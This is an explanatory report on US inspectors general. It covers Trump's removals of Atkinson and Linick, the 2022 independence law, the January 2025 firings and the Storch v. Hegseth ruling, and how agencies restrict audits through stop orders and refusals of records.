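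The law gave Atkinson 14 days to decide whether the complaint raised an "urgent concern" and appeared credible. If it did, he had to send it to the director of national intelligence, who was supposed to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Atkinson sent it on August 26 to Joseph Maguire, the acting director, but Maguire did not forward it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised on September 3 that the complaint was not an "urgent concern," because it did not involve an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

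Atkinson disagreed. In a letter on September 9, he told the chair and the senior Republican of the House Intelligence Committee that the complaint existed (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). Eight days later, he reported a deadlock with Maguire in a second letter. According to PBS, Atkinson wrote that Maguire's position did not seem consistent with past practice, though he did not accuse Maguire of bad faith. The committee subpoenaed Maguire, and the administration released a redacted version of the complaint in late September. The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

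Atkinson had not seen the White House's record of the call. He did not need to hand over the complaint, because the House committee could demand it once its members knew about it. But Trump's opponents controlled the House and had good reason to pursue the matter. The same letter might have had no effect if the president's allies had run the committee.

On Friday, April 3, 2020, Trump notified the Senate Intelligence Committee that he was removing Atkinson, effective in 30 days. He wrote that he "no longer" had the fullest confidence in Atkinson, according to NPR's *President Trump fires Intelligence Community Inspector General Michael Atkinson* (2020). The White House immediately put Atkinson on paid leave. When a reporter asked about the removal at a coronavirus briefing the next day, Trump said Atkinson had done "a terrible job," had taken "a fake report" to Congress and was "not a big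 Trump fan," according to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project. On Sunday Atkinson said it was "hard not to think" that he had lost the president's confidence for doing his legal duty, according to CNN's *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing* (2020).

The motive for firing a watchdog is usually hard to prove, but here the president tied the dismissal to a report to Congress. He also objected that Atkinson had rushed a weak complaint forward without checking it against the record of the call. Republicans had criticized the complaint from the start. McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three senior House Republicans, described its allegations in a letter to Atkinson as based on press reports and speculation, among other things.

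In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released records of Atkinson's inquiry along with a press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (ODNI, 2026). According to the release, Atkinson had interviewed four people, none of whom had firsthand knowledge of the call, and had never asked for the transcript. The complainant had not told Atkinson's investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic staff of the House Intelligence Committee. The Justice Department later found no violation of campaign finance law.

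These are fair criticisms of the evidence, but they do not show that Atkinson broke the law. He had 14 days to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible, and he told Congress that he had not established whether the alleged acts took place. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, made a similar point about the deadline in his comments on the dismissal. *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (Grassley, 2020) warned that requiring a full investigation first could keep important information from Congress and discourage employees from coming forward. But Grassley understood the president's irritation and acknowledged that the Office of Legal Counsel was on Trump's side.

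Gabbard's release also said that Atkinson had asked the inspectors general of the State, Justice and Defense Departments whether they could carry on if someone stopped him, which she presented as an abuse of the process. It was also a sensible precaution because he could lose his job at any time, though a president can dismiss those three inspectors general too.

Atkinson lost his job and may now face a criminal investigation. Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported in CNN's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment* that Gabbard's office confirmed in April 2026 that it had asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation connected with the impeachment. An intelligence official said the request was aimed at Atkinson and the complainant, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ODNI sends criminal referrals to DOJ for ex-IG, whistleblower*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat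 on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted that it would "amount to nothing" but would frighten future whistleblowers. An inspector general deciding whether to report a president now has to consider the risk of prosecution as well as dismissal.

Congress closed the gap that had let Maguire withhold the complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence authorization law for 2022 gave inspectors general in the intelligence agencies sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

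### Steve Linick and the acting inspectors general

Trump's other true removal that spring was of Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general. Trump notified Congress on May 15, 2020, again writing that he had lost confidence in the inspector general. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had recommended the removal, and Linick was reportedly investigating Pompeo for "suspected abuse of office," according to Mediaite's *GOP Sen. Chuck Grassley Demands Trump Give ‘Detailed Reasoning’*.

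The State Department gave its reasons four weeks later, all concerning an inquiry into who had leaked information about one of Linick's reports to a journalist. The department accused him of failing to refer the leak formally to the council of inspectors general, choosing the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate instead, breaking email rules and refusing to give its leaders the results. Grassley was skeptical, pointing out that the council does not usually investigate leaks, that inspectors general often check one another's offices, and that Linick may have withheld the results to protect his independence.

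The remaining cases involved acting officials. The 30-day rule did not cover them at the time, so a president could replace one immediately by naming someone else, without explaining the decision to Congress.

Glenn Fine was the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, and his fellow inspectors general had just chosen him to lead a committee overseeing about $2 trillion in coronavirus relief. On April 7, four days after moving to remove Atkinson, Trump gave Fine's acting post to Sean O'Donnell, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency. Fine kept a job in the office but lost the committee appointment, as the New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020) pointed out. Trump thus changed who led pandemic oversight without formally removing an inspector general.

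Mitch Behm became the acting inspector general at the Transportation Department after the confirmed one retired. Trump replaced Behm with Howard Elliott on May 15, the day he moved to remove Linick. Elliott also ran the department's pipeline safety agency, which his new office was supposed to audit. House Democrats began investigating the change, citing the office's review of whether Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao had given Kentucky favorable treatment. The White House described Elliott as highly qualified and promised that he would consult ethics officials.

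Christi Grimm, who was running the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services, kept her job. In early April her office reported that hospitals were short of coronavirus tests and protective equipment. Trump disputed the report at a briefing and on Twitter, as a letter published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats noted. On May 1 he nominated someone else as permanent inspector general, but the Senate never confirmed the nominee. A nomination is a normal way to fill a vacancy, so her case is weaker evidence of retaliation than Atkinson's.

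### How paid leave defeated the notice period

Paid leave kept an inspector general from working while Congress considered the president's notice. Atkinson and Linick lost control of their offices almost immediately, and successors chosen by the president took over their investigations. Stephen Akard, the new acting inspector general at the State Department, came from the department's own management, where he ran the Office of Foreign Missions. Even if Congress had persuaded the president to reverse the removals by the thirtieth day, the successors would have had a month to read the files and change their offices' priorities.

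Eight senators from both parties objected on April 8. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee printed their letter in *Following ICIG Removal, Peters Joins Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence* (2020). The senators wrote that Trump had "effectively removed" Atkinson before the notice period ended and that Congress had never meant for lost confidence to be a full explanation. They asked for details by April 13.

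The White House (2020) replied on May 26 in a letter to Grassley from its counsel, Pat Cipollone. He argued that Trump had followed Obama's approach to Walpin, which the appeals court had approved, and had used similar words. He also called the notice requirement constitutionally doubtful and said Trump had complied as a matter of "accommodation and presidential prerogative." The first President Bush had taken the same position in 1989, promising to give reasons out of "comity," or courtesy to Congress, "rather than statutory obligation." On this view, a president can stop giving notice at any time.

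The letter did not explain either removal, so on June 4 Grassley announced that he was blocking two of Trump's nominees, including Christopher Miller, the choice to head the National Counterterrorism Center. On June 12 the administration sent the State Department's complaints about the leak inquiry as its reasons for removing Linick. For Atkinson, it enclosed the transcript of Trump's remarks to reporters and called them the official explanation. Grassley did not think the remarks justified firing Atkinson, but he accepted that they met the legal requirement and stopped blocking the nominees.

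Congress received the reasons for Atkinson's removal nearly six weeks after it took effect on May 3, too late to use them, and neither man returned to his post. Congress received the reasons at all largely because one senior member of the president's party was willing to hold up appointments.

### What the 2022 law changed

Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill on June 18, 2020, the day he made his statement about the two removals. Congress passed a later version, the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, as part of the annual defense bill in December 2022. Most of its provisions respond to something Obama or Trump had done.

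The act requires the president to give Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days before removing or transferring an inspector general. A bare statement of lost confidence is no longer enough. But the law still accepts any reason, so a president could arguably satisfy it with a detailed letter saying that an inspector general had sent Congress a complaint the president considered false, much as Trump told reporters about Atkinson.

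The act also requires the president to notify Congress 15 days before putting an inspector general on leave, and it bars him from doing so during the 30-day removal period. The exception is for an inspector general whose presence at work would pose a threat of a type listed in federal leave law. Some of these threats are concrete, such as danger to other people or the destruction of evidence, which the Office of Senator Susan Collins' *Securing Inspector General Independence (SIGI) Act of 2021* (2021) mentions in its summary of an earlier bill. But the list also includes threats to "legitimate government interests," which a president could interpret broadly.

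New rules on vacancies limit who can take over. The office's "first assistant," normally the deputy, becomes acting inspector general automatically. The president may choose someone else only from among officials who already work in an inspector general's office, and must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Neither Akard nor Elliott would have qualified. O'Donnell would have, but Trump would have had to explain the choice and wait a month, during which Fine would have stayed in charge of pandemic oversight.

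Finally, when a president removes an inspector general or puts one on leave, the acting successor has 15 days to report to Congress on the office's current work. Committees can then ask what happened to a particular investigation. But the report's value depends partly on the successor, whom the president may have chosen.

The act sets no penalty for ignoring these rules and does not promise a dismissed inspector general reinstatement.

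### Why Congress did not require good cause

The House had voted for stronger protection. On May 15, 2020, the day Trump moved against Linick, it passed a pandemic relief bill that would have allowed removal only for listed reasons, such as malfeasance or abuse of authority. It tried again in 2021 with H.R. 2662, which listed nine grounds, including neglect of duty, a felony conviction and gross waste of funds, and would have required the president to have documentation for any of them. The Senate committee that handled the bill built its version around detailed reasons for a removal instead of a list of permitted grounds. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, told the committee that he strongly supported its bill.

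Constitutional doubts probably played a large part in Congress's decision not to give inspectors general for-cause protection. In April 2021 the Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress could probably give most of them that protection, because their powers are so limited. But it warned of "significant uncertainty" as the Supreme Court kept narrowing the exceptions to the president's removal power. *Free Enterprise Fund* added to the risk at agencies whose leaders already had for-cause protection. In June 2021, in *Collins v. Yellen*, the justices struck down another for-cause rule. A law that only required the president to give notice and reasons for a removal was more likely to survive in court.

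For-cause protection also faced practical objections. Congress had dropped a for-cause clause in 2008 after inspectors general disagreed about it. That clause, sponsored by Representative Jim Cooper, listed permanent incapacity among the grounds for removal, according to POGO's *Lessons Learned from Obama's Removal of CNCS Inspector General*. Some experts feared that an inspector general whom the president could not easily remove would become isolated from the agency and lose the cooperation that audits depend on.

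Congress also had a political reason to leave the removal power itself intact. The Senate was evenly divided in 2021 and 2022, so the bill needed Republican support. Grassley, its best-known Republican advocate, wanted presidents to explain removals but did not want to limit their power to make them. He said in 2020 that he had "never questioned" the president's constitutional authority to remove inspectors general.

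### The first removals under the new law

Joe Biden was the first president to use the new procedure. On March 29, 2024, he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays benefits to railroad workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) describes the notice, in which Biden repeated the old phrase about lacking the "fullest confidence." This time the White House also gave reasons. The Integrity Committee, the arm of the inspectors general's council that investigates misconduct by its members, had found "credible evidence" that Dickman abused his staff and had tried to impede its investigation.

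Biden put Dickman on leave immediately, after determining that his presence threatened legitimate government interests. The inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, became acting head while keeping his job there. Grassley objected that the notice gave too little detail about the removal and the leave. Biden had followed the form of the law, but he used its broadest exception the first time he removed anyone under it. Immediate leave made sense if the allegations were true, because a manager accused of obstructing an investigation should not supervise the witnesses.

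In May 2024 Biden gave notice that he would replace Roderick Anderson, the acting inspector general of the Commerce Department. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee had asked him to do so while they investigated claims of mismanagement and retaliation against whistleblowers in his office. Biden cited their request, waited the required 30 days and chose Jill Baisinger from the inspector general's office at the Interior Department.

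Both cases began with complaints from outside the White House, and the president had no obvious personal reason to silence the office in either one. They show that a willing president can follow the 2022 law without much trouble. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress.

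## The January 2025 firings and Storch v. Hegseth

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general, the count given by both Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* and CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The White House personnel office told them in two-sentence emails that their jobs were over, "effective immediately," because of "changing priorities." Their agencies then cut off their access to government devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

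Trump fired the inspectors general of most large domestic departments and of the Defense and State Departments. Those he fired included Christi Grimm of Health and Human Services, whose report on hospital shortages he had disputed in 2020, and the inspectors general of Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Education, Labor, Interior and the Small Business Administration. He also fired the Transportation Department's inspector general, whom he had nominated himself. Those he kept included Joseph Cuffari of the Department of Homeland Security, who was still inspector general in March 2026. According to *Undoing Accountability*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined. The nearest precedent is Reagan's removal of 15 in 1981, when the law let a president give his reasons afterward.

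The White House called the 17 "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had "weaponized the justice system." Since 2022, Congress had required detailed reasons for each removal. Even if the charge was true of some of them, a general charge against the whole group falls well short of that. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump that he had not followed the law and asked him to send the notice and reasons "immediately." Eight months later, he had not replied. In 2020 Grassley had blocked two nominees until the White House answered him. This time the Senate confirmed a replacement for the fired Veterans Affairs inspector general while the letter was still unanswered.

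### The case for reinstatement

Eight of the 17 sued on February 12, 2025, in the federal district court in Washington. The case is named for Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense. The plaintiffs argued that a president has no authority to remove an inspector general without giving Congress notice or reasons, and that the firings therefore had no legal effect and all eight still held their posts. They asked the court to declare this and to award them back pay.

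The fired inspectors general asked the court to bar the agency heads from obstructing their work or recognizing anyone else as inspector general. They did not ask for an order against Trump himself, probably because courts are very reluctant to issue one against a president.

The plaintiffs also had to show that the notice requirement was constitutional. They argued that inspectors general "are properly classified as federal employees," not officers, because cabinet secretaries supervise them. Congress has long regulated the dismissal of ordinary employees. But the plaintiffs also stated in their complaint that the eight of them oversaw more than $5 trillion in annual spending and agencies employing about 80 percent of the federal workforce, which made it hard to accept that they were ordinary employees.

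Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting reinstatement, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. They stressed that inspectors general write their reports for Congress. That point became more useful after *Slaughter*, which left open whether Congress may protect from removal officials who only gather information to help it legislate.

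### The case for the president

The government argued that the law does not require a president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before firing an inspector general, and that any such requirement would violate the Constitution. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the president to give his reasons "not later than 30 days before the removal." It also would not have excused Trump, because he never notified Congress. The constitutional argument is much stronger.

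Eric Soskin, one of the fired inspectors general, took the government's side. He had been the Transportation Department's inspector general since Trump's first term and had earlier spent 14 years as a Justice Department lawyer. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025), he argued that inspectors general are principal officers, whom a president must be able to remove at any time.

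Soskin argued that inspectors general have no real superior below the president, because an agency head cannot fire them, put them on leave or stop an audit. They hire their own staff, and Congress gives them separate funds. In 1994, a federal appeals court called the agency head's supervision "nominal", and inspectors general have since relied on that word to resist interference.

Soskin also described a meeting on the morning of January 24, hours before the firings, where he and many of the plaintiffs discussed the president's new orders on office attendance and diversity programs. Most of those present said they would carry out the orders separately from their agencies and report directly to the White House. Soskin took this as proof that the president was their only real supervisor.

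Soskin thought that inspectors general had too much power to be protected from removal, even if they were inferior officers. They can subpoena companies and command armed agents, and the one at Health and Human Services alone made 2,754 referrals to prosecutors in fiscal year 2024. He objected that the plaintiffs were inconsistent in calling their role narrow when they defended the notice requirement but sweeping when they described what the country had lost.

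He also warned that winning on the plaintiffs' theory would damage the office. An inspector general can say "no" to a famous cabinet secretary partly because the two have similar standing. If a court declared inspectors general to be supervised employees, agency heads might try to supervise them. He thought inspectors general had always owed their independence from the president to a tradition of presidents letting them stay, one "founded in presidential respect," rather than to law. The warning about agency heads is convincing. But a tradition that depends on the president's respect can't protect inspectors general from a president who doesn't respect them, as Soskin's own dismissal showed.

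### Principal officers, inferior officers or employees

"Employee" fits inspectors general worst of the three descriptions. An officer exercises "significant authority" under federal law, and inspectors general probably qualify because they can demand documents from private companies and have a court enforce the demand. The size of the office matters less than this authority. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth 2026) discusses Mary Comans, who was chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency until the administration fired her in February 2025. She supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, yet the judge in her case doubted that she was an officer, because her superiors made most of the important decisions.

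Deciding whether an inspector general is a "principal" or an "inferior" officer is harder. Courts ask whether someone below the president directs the official's work, can overrule their decisions and can dismiss them. The agency head cannot direct an inspector general's audits or rewrite the findings, which suggests a principal officer. But the findings are not binding and the agency head may reject every recommendation, so an inspector general makes few final decisions that anyone could overrule. That suggests an inferior officer, or an adviser with unusual investigative powers.

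Soskin's theory would also invalidate the appointments of half of all inspectors general. Agency heads appoint those 35, and they cannot appoint principal officers, so the appointments would be invalid if freedom from supervision over audits were enough to make someone a principal officer. His argument is stronger for the inspectors general whom only the president can dismiss, including the eight who sued. But Congress gave that power only to the president to keep agency heads from firing their own auditors. It would be odd if protecting inspectors general from agency heads made it unconstitutional to add a modest protection from the president.

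*Quit Breathing Down My Neck* (Weisberger, 2026) treats whether inspectors general are officers and whether they are principal or inferior officers as separate questions, and proposes rewriting the statute to secure their independence. Congress could make it clearer which kind of officer they are, for example by stating what an agency head's "general supervision" includes. But more supervision by agency heads would strengthen the claim that inspectors general are inferior officers while making them less independent of the people they audit.

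### Judge Reyes's ruling

The case went to Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee. The plaintiffs had waited three weeks after the firings before filing an emergency motion on February 14. At a ten-minute hearing that day, Reyes threatened them with sanctions if they did not withdraw it, according to New York Times reporting summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

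In March she asked the plaintiffs why the public interest favored reinstating them, given that they "might serve only 30 days and while on administrative leave." At a long hearing on March 27 she raised that doubt again, but also said she was uncomfortable with letting Trump break the law without consequence. She ruled almost six months later. In the meantime, Trump nominated replacements for several plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs repeatedly told the court about the nominations and asked for a quick decision.

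Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025. She first addressed the Inspector General Act (IGA), writing, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." Trump had given Congress neither notice nor a rationale for the firings.

But a plaintiff who wants a court order, and not just money, must normally show irreparable harm, meaning an injury that a later payment cannot repair. Reyes held that the plaintiffs had not shown this, because they had lost at most the chance to work through a 30-day notice period. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required letters and lawfully remove them a month later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach." The plaintiffs did not dispute that the president could remove inspectors general, so in her view he had unlawfully exercised a power he did have.

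She did not decide whether the notice requirement is constitutional. She assumed that it was when she considered harm, and the plaintiffs still lost. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) quotes her as saying that the precedents limiting removal stood on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice." The Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Slaughter* two days earlier, so she suspended the case until the justices ruled and left the claim for back pay undecided.

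The headlines about an "obvious" violation need a qualification. Trump did not follow the statute, and nobody seriously argued that he had. But if the notice requirement is unconstitutional, he had no duty to follow it and the firings were lawful. The plaintiffs won their claim that he violated the statute, but the harder question of whether the requirement is constitutional is still undecided.

Reyes may also have underestimated how much a month in office mattered. To repeat the firings lawfully, Trump would have had to write a detailed, case-specific explanation for each inspector general, and he might have found one or more of the firings hard to justify. The plaintiffs could have finished reports and briefed committees while Congress read his reasons. However, the law accepts any reason, and the president could have tried to put the plaintiffs on leave by declaring them a threat to "legitimate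 Government interests," as Biden did with Martin Dickman. Reinstatement might then have produced written explanations without returning the eight plaintiffs to work.

### The notice requirement after Slaughter

*Slaughter* struck down a law that limited the president's reasons for dismissing an official. The notice requirement for inspectors general still lets a president remove one for any reason, including disloyalty or an unwelcome report, as long as he waits 30 days and tells Congress why. The majority's rule was that officials under the president's control "must be removable by the President at will," and inspectors general still are, after the 30-day wait.

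Soskin argued that the delay makes the requirement worse than for-cause protection. Even before *Slaughter*, a president with good cause could fire an FTC commissioner immediately, but he must keep an inspector general for another month no matter what the person has done. This is a problem in serious cases, though the exception for leave reduces it by letting the president shut a dangerous inspector general out of the office during the 30 days, provided he gives Congress a detailed explanation.

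Parts of the majority opinion help each side. The Court rejected Slaughter's claim that Congress may allow removal "only for certain causes and through certain processes," and a notice period is a process. It also compared removal to the pardon power, and few people would think Congress could make a president wait 30 days to grant a pardon. But the majority's main objection to Slaughter's proposal was that it would let Congress take whole departments away from the president, and requiring a month's notice before he dismisses an inspector general would do far less.

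*Trump v. Cook* offers the inspectors general little help, even though it emphasizes fair procedure. According to the ABA Journal, Chief Justice Roberts objected that the government's position would let a president fire a Federal Reserve governor "without any notice before, and without any judicial check after." Roberts meant notice to the governor, which followed from for-cause protection that the Court had found valid. Inspectors general have no such protection, and notice of their removal goes to Congress.

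The first ruling on inferior officers after *Slaughter* is more encouraging for inspectors general. In Comans's case, Judge Michael Nachmanoff, of a federal court in Virginia, held in July 2026 that Congress can still protect some officers below the top rank. He asked whether a restriction "impedes the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty," and answered no. A 30-day wait should easily pass that test. But he relied on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 case about an officer appointed by a department head. That precedent fits the 35 inspectors general chosen by agency heads much better than the eight who sued, who were all appointed by a president. The government also maintains that *Slaughter* covers inferior officers, and Baker and colleagues expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court soon.

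A court could also uphold only part of the requirement. The duty to tell Congress the reasons takes only some privacy from the president. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opposed even that in 1977, but in 2019 it suggested that such a duty would be valid if it set no time limit and the president could give "whatever reasons (if any)" he liked. The 30-day wait is more vulnerable because it keeps in office an official the president wants to remove. The ban on placing the inspector general on leave during those 30 days is more vulnerable still, since it can force the president to keep that person in charge of investigations. If the courts kept only the duty to explain, Congress would learn why an inspector general was removed but would lose the time to object beforehand.

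### Back pay

The lawsuit resumed after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The two sides filed a joint report on July 13, the deadline Reyes had set. On July 20 she gave them until August 3 to request a conference about their planned motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. She scheduled the conference for the week of August 24. At that point, 18 months after the firings, the plaintiffs had won no relief.

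Money is the traditional remedy in these disputes, and Soskin pointed out that the leading cases on removal, including *Myers* and *Humphrey's Executor*, began as claims for unpaid salary. A claim for back pay does not require proof of irreparable harm, the requirement that defeated the request for reinstatement. A court would also have difficulty deciding the claim without ruling on the Constitution, because the government owes nothing for ignoring an invalid law. A fairly small dispute over salaries may therefore determine whether presidents must give Congress notice.

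If the firings had no legal effect, as the plaintiffs argue, they might claim their salaries until Trump removes them properly. Under Reyes's reasoning about harm, they might recover only about one month's pay each, because Trump could have removed them lawfully after 30 days. In either case, the Treasury would pay, not Trump.

### A duty without a remedy

Reyes's reasoning would apply to almost any violation of the notice requirement. Because the law lets a president remove an inspector general after 30 days, an inspector general who gets no notice loses at most 30 days in office. If a month's lost work is not irreparable harm, no court will order reinstatement, however openly the president ignores the law. Congress gave Lisa Cook stronger protection. She had a right to keep her seat at the Federal Reserve unless the president proved cause, so a court could protect more than a month in office.

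The lawsuit also could not repair the harm that had most concerned Congress. Its members lost their chance to ask questions and object before the inspectors general left in January 2025, but the plaintiffs were eight dismissed officials, and the judge weighed the injury to them. The senators who supported the suit were not parties to it. Congress can pressure the president in other ways, such as holding up nominees and withholding money, but only if a majority, or at least one determined senator, is willing to do so.

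Such a duty can still influence a president who wants to be seen to obey the law. Biden gave notice and reasons in 2024 without a court order. Mark Greenblatt, the fired inspector general of the Interior Department, welcomed Reyes's finding even though he was not a plaintiff and it returned nobody to office. "As a nation of laws, that recognition matters," he said. But a president who does not mind such a finding can benefit from ignoring the requirement, because he avoids giving reasons that Congress could test and gets his own choices into office sooner. Reyes's finding that Trump had broken the law came seven months after Congress's 30-day notice period would have ended.

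## Limiting inspectors general without firing them

An administration can restrict inspectors general without the publicity and lawsuits that followed the firings of January 2025. Department heads can refuse to hand over records, and some can order an investigation to stop. The White House can withhold their funding, leave posts empty or fill them with allies.

### The power to stop an investigation

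The Inspector General Act generally forbids agency heads to stop an audit or investigation, but Congress has made exceptions for several who handle secrets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted seven in *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009): the heads of the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security Departments, the CIA, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve. The director of national intelligence gained a similar power when Congress created the intelligence community's inspector general in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* gives the energy secretary a narrower power, to withhold certain nuclear and intelligence information.

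| Official | Section of law | Grounds | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of defense | 5 U.S.C. 408 | To preserve national security interests | Inspector general reports the order within 30 days; secretary gives reasons within another 30 |
| Secretary of the treasury | 5 U.S.C. 412 | To prevent disclosure of listed information or significant harm to national interests | Inspector general forwards the secretary's reasons within 30 days |
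| Attorney general | 5 U.S.C. 413 | Same as the Treasury | Same as the Treasury |
| Secretary of homeland security | 5 U.S.C. 417 | Same as the Treasury, or to preserve national security | Inspector general reports the order and says whether he or she agrees |
| Secretary of energy (access only) | 5 U.S.C. 421 | To protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | Inspector general sends a statement within 30 days |
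| CIA director | 50 U.S.C. 3517 | To protect vital national security interests | Director gives the intelligence committees reasons within 7 days |
| Director of national intelligence | 50 U.S.C. 3033 | Same as the CIA | Same as the CIA |

Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary has "authority, direction, and control" over the inspector general's work on operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, some criminal investigations and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. This control is much tighter than the "general supervision" that applies elsewhere, and the secretary can even stop an inquiry before it starts.

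The treasury secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect certain kinds of information, including policy deliberations that could move markets if they became public. But the U.S. Code exempts the separate inspector general who oversees the IRS from this power, so the secretary could not, for example, use it to stop an inquiry into politically motivated tax audits.

The head of the Treasury, Justice or Homeland Security Department need only decide that stopping an inspector general's inquiry is necessary to prevent the disclosure of information listed in the department's statute. Almost everything in a secret program could be on that list. None of these statutes lets the inspector general appeal.

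These powers also weaken Eric Soskin's argument that inspectors general have no real superior below the president. His argument fits his old post at the Transportation Department, whose secretary cannot stop an audit, better than it fits the Defense Department or the CIA.

Congress had sensible reasons for the exceptions, since an audit could expose an undercover agent or a military plan. The only use GAO had found by 2009 looks legitimate. On January 23, 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to delay a report on the department's handling of cases linked to cocaine trafficking and the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the CIA had supported. She said its release would reveal information about an ongoing drug investigation. The inspector general told Congress the same day. Reno lifted the order in July, after the investigation ended, and the inspector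 general published the report unchanged eight days later.

A department head may not need to use the power if the inspector general knows it exists. In a letter to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026), a Democrat, wrote that the department's general counsel had repeatedly reminded the inspector general's office of section 417, which no secretary had ever invoked. He had also demanded a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. Duckworth suspected that these reminders explained why the office had been slow to investigate after Border Patrol agents fatally shot Alex Pretti, a US citizen. She had no direct evidence, but the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, later confirmed that Noem wanted the list to consider which inquiries to end.

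### Access to records

A formal order to stop an inquiry must be reported to Congress, but an agency can stall the inquiry without one by refusing to provide records. The best-known dispute of this kind began at the Justice Department in 2010, when FBI lawyers decided that laws protecting wiretap, grand jury and credit records also applied to the department's inspector general. The FBI had previously handed over such records. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, needed permission from the department's leaders to get them, and he objected that an auditor should not have to ask the people he audits.

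In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel largely sided with the FBI, concluding that the Inspector General Act's provision for access to "all records" was too general to override those specific secrecy laws. Congress rejected this reading in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. Under that act, a secrecy law now limits an inspector general's access only if it expressly says so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also made it easier for inspectors general to compare computer records from different agencies.

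The 2016 act settled the legal question but gave inspectors general no way to force a department to comply. On March 2, 2026, Cuffari told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, lists 11 refusals. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, had let Cuffari's staff use its main enforcement database for about ten years, then cut them off in November 2025. The department offered extracts from some other databases, but Cuffari replied that his auditors could not tell whether an extract was complete.

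The most serious refusal affected a criminal investigation with national security implications. In April 2025 Cuffari's investigators asked to use a counterintelligence database. The department proposed conditions that would have revealed details of the case to people who might have been connected to the suspects. In July the department agreed to give access if the director of national intelligence authorized it. Cuffari's office had that authorization by September 5 but still could not use the database.

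James Percival, the department's general counsel, wrote in January 2026 that Cuffari's office must first justify its requests under "six distinct variables" and warned against "fishing expeditions." Cuffari answered that the variables were not in the Inspector General Act and that he had never asked for unlimited access. Noem told a House hearing that she was not blocking any investigations and that Cuffari wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department."

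The department has a reasonable argument about the live databases, because the Act guarantees access to records but does not clearly allow auditors to search a whole system whenever they like. The argument is much weaker for the criminal case, where investigators had a specific need and the director's approval. Percival cited no statute limiting Cuffari's access, and Noem had not invoked section 417.

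Such disputes predate the second Trump administration. Cuffari was already complaining in 2024 that delays and denials had slowed his audits, according to Government Executive's *GOP lawmakers raise concerns over DHS report redactions, OIG cooperation* (2024). One of the 11 refusals concerned a request he made ten days before Trump took office. The refusals also affected inquiries that Trump's supporters had reason to want. *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that one of Noem's policies had impeded an inquiry into disaster workers who passed over houses with Trump signs. The department's leaders may have wanted to control their inspector general's work as a whole, not just to hide particular facts.

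On March 25, after Noem had left office, Senators Welch and Blumenthal (2026) asked Cuffari whether the refusals were affecting any inquiry into advertising contracts she had approved.

### Secrecy compartments

The government divides its most sensitive secrets into compartments, and a top-secret clearance alone does not give access to them. The agency that owns the information must approve each person, who then receives a briefing, known as indoctrination or being "read in." An inspector general cannot request access to a compartment without knowing it exists, and even then can be held up waiting for the briefing.

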